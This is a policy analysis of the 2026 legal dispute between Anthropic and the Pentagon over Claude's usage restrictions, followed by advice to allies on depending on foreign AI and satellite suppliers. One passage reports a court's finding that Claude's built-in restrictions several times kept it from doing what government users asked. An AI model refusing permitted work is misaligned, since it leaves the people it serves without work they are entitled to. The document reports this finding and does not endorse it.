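The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an unusually well-documented example of an organisation refusing a stronger partner's terms, because it went to court. Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, and its terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

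Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that using the Act would imply Anthropic was essential to national security, while the supply chain designation would imply it was a danger to national security.

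Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. But the talks continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

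### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, an older procurement law, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or maliciously alter a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

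A 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under this law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that good intentions make no difference under the law. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

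Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. For now, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

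The government has not treated Anthropic consistently. Lin cites news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven.

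### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic trains each new model and no armed force can keep using an old one for years, even though Anthropic can't access a model already running on military systems. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court's majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

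Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. He said, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports in the court record connect to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

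Others defended the Pentagon's position more generally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Jerry McGinn of CSIS pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) that if contractors could limit lawful uses, the Pentagon would have to negotiate permitted uses for every contract.

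Anthropic replies that the limits existed only in the contract, that it could not enforce them technically or shut Claude down, and that the Pentagon could test every new version before using it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation Michael mentioned. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage rules.

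If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic's offer had a flaw. A commander should not have to call a company during an attack, and anyone who wants an exception should write it out fully in advance. But that flaw is a reason to change the clause or the supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could go further, because cutting ties completely spared it a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

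OpenAI said on 27 February that it shared Anthropic's red lines, and it announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Because that deal relies on the Pentagon's own policy on human control, OpenAI's limit may loosen if the policy does, whereas Anthropic's exceptions would have stayed the same. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei, who had just lost the customer to OpenAI, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

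### Did refusing change the Pentagon's conduct?

The refusal changed who supplies the Pentagon, but there is no public sign that it changed what the Pentagon wants to be free to do. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The ban took months to have its full effect, and American forces reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Anthropic's narrower achievement was to withhold permission for two uses it considered unsafe.

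The case is weak evidence about refusals in general. Outsiders don't know whether the Pentagon has used any model for either purpose, so they can't compare its conduct before and after the refusal. The Pentagon could also replace Anthropic, which gave the company much less leverage than an ally that owns an air base or the only radar facing the enemy. If every leading AI company had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting the limits and using worse models.

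The penalty may influence other companies more than the refusal did. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns of growing uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). This matters to allies because a supplier that fears blacklisting may not disclose what its model does badly.

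### What the ban meant for allies

NATO's version of Maven supports models from Mistral and Meta, so the ban had no direct effect on its language models. Allies that relied on American forces' output had a less visible problem. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

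Two American forces on the same platform may therefore have relied on different language models for some weeks. An ally could not tell which model had written a summary unless the summary included the model's name. Joint tests that had included Claude also stopped applying to each force when it switched models.

The removal order also covered the Pentagon's contracts with the defence industry. A European company with such a contract would presumably have had to stop using Claude for that work, even if its own government had approved the model. According to Fortune (2026), Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

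The president posted the order on social media on a Friday afternoon, and no ally could have stopped it. But C can ask B to name the model and version on every summary, and to tell C the same day if B's government orders a change to software that C relies on.

### Depending on a foreign supplier

How soon a cut-off would affect C depends on what C holds. If C runs a model on its own computers, the supplier may be unable to switch it off. C could keep using the model, but without new versions it would gradually fall behind. Palantir says nobody can switch off NATO's Maven, but even if that is correct, it does not guarantee updates.

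A service that runs on the supplier's equipment can stop within minutes. Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, is such a service. In February 2024 Mike Gallagher, chair of the US House committee on China, wrote to Elon Musk that SpaceX was possibly withholding Starshield in and around Taiwan, where American forces might need it. SpaceX said it was complying with all its government contracts. If the US government could be unsure where a service it pays for will work, a small ally should ask for a written list of the places and uses its own service covers.

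The supplier's government can also block access to AI models. If the US government denies a NATO member the models most capable of cyberattacks, that member cannot use them to find the vulnerabilities in its own networks, but a better-equipped enemy might find them. Those vulnerabilities then endanger everyone connected to the networks.

### The cost of a fallback, and of leaving

A fallback is usable only if C's staff can switch to it quickly and have practised doing so. Even the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to the website Circlo. The Pentagon took Claude out of Maven after about seven months, but this does not show that the replacements work as well.

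Suppose C pays $60 million a year for its main platform, about the same as Poland's Maven contract. The other figures are illustrative. C spends $4 million a year on 40 analysts who can work without the platform, $2 million on keeping a second model accredited, and $1 million on monthly practice. This fallback costs $7 million a year, about 12% of the platform's price. With a one-in-ten chance each year of losing the platform, the fallback is worth buying if it would save C at least $70 million when that happened.

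C also needs terms for leaving. It should ask for six months' notice, security fixes until the last day, and a copy of its data in a format that other systems can read. A should delete C's video and confirm the deletion. But A can't easily remove what its models have already learned from the video, so C must decide before sharing anything whether A may train on it. C's right to see A's records has to outlast the arrangement, because an investigation may begin years later. The two countries should also keep exchanging missile warnings and aircraft positions, since they may still be flying in the same airspace.

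### Would national systems make allies safer?

Some European governments want their own systems, like France's Arcadia. In December 2024 the European Union signed a contract for IRIS², a network of about 290 communications satellites with an estimated cost of €10.6 billion. The EU expected full service around 2030, so the network won't help an ally that loses a satellite link before then.

Supporters of national systems argue that a country is safer when no foreign company or president can change its software. A country with its own system can also set the terms of use and inspect the code. Having different systems also helps the coalition, because netting that hides a launcher from one country's detector may not hide it from another's.

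But a small country's own detector may be less accurate, because the country has fewer images to train it on and fewer users to notice faults. It could easily become the least tested system in the coalition. It may also run on American chips or an American language model, which would leave some of the dependence in place. Each new platform also has to work with the others. If every pair of six platforms needs its own translator, the coalition needs 15, and any of them could drop a restriction attached to the data.

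For most small allies, a poorly tested and badly connected system is probably more dangerous than a foreign one. They would do better to use a shared platform and keep control of what they would need if they left it or lost access: their data and logs, their trained analysts, and the ability to swap one language model for another. France can afford a complete alternative, and several smaller countries could pay for one together. Any country or group that builds one should test it on the same images as Maven before relying on it, and publish the formats other countries need to connect to it.
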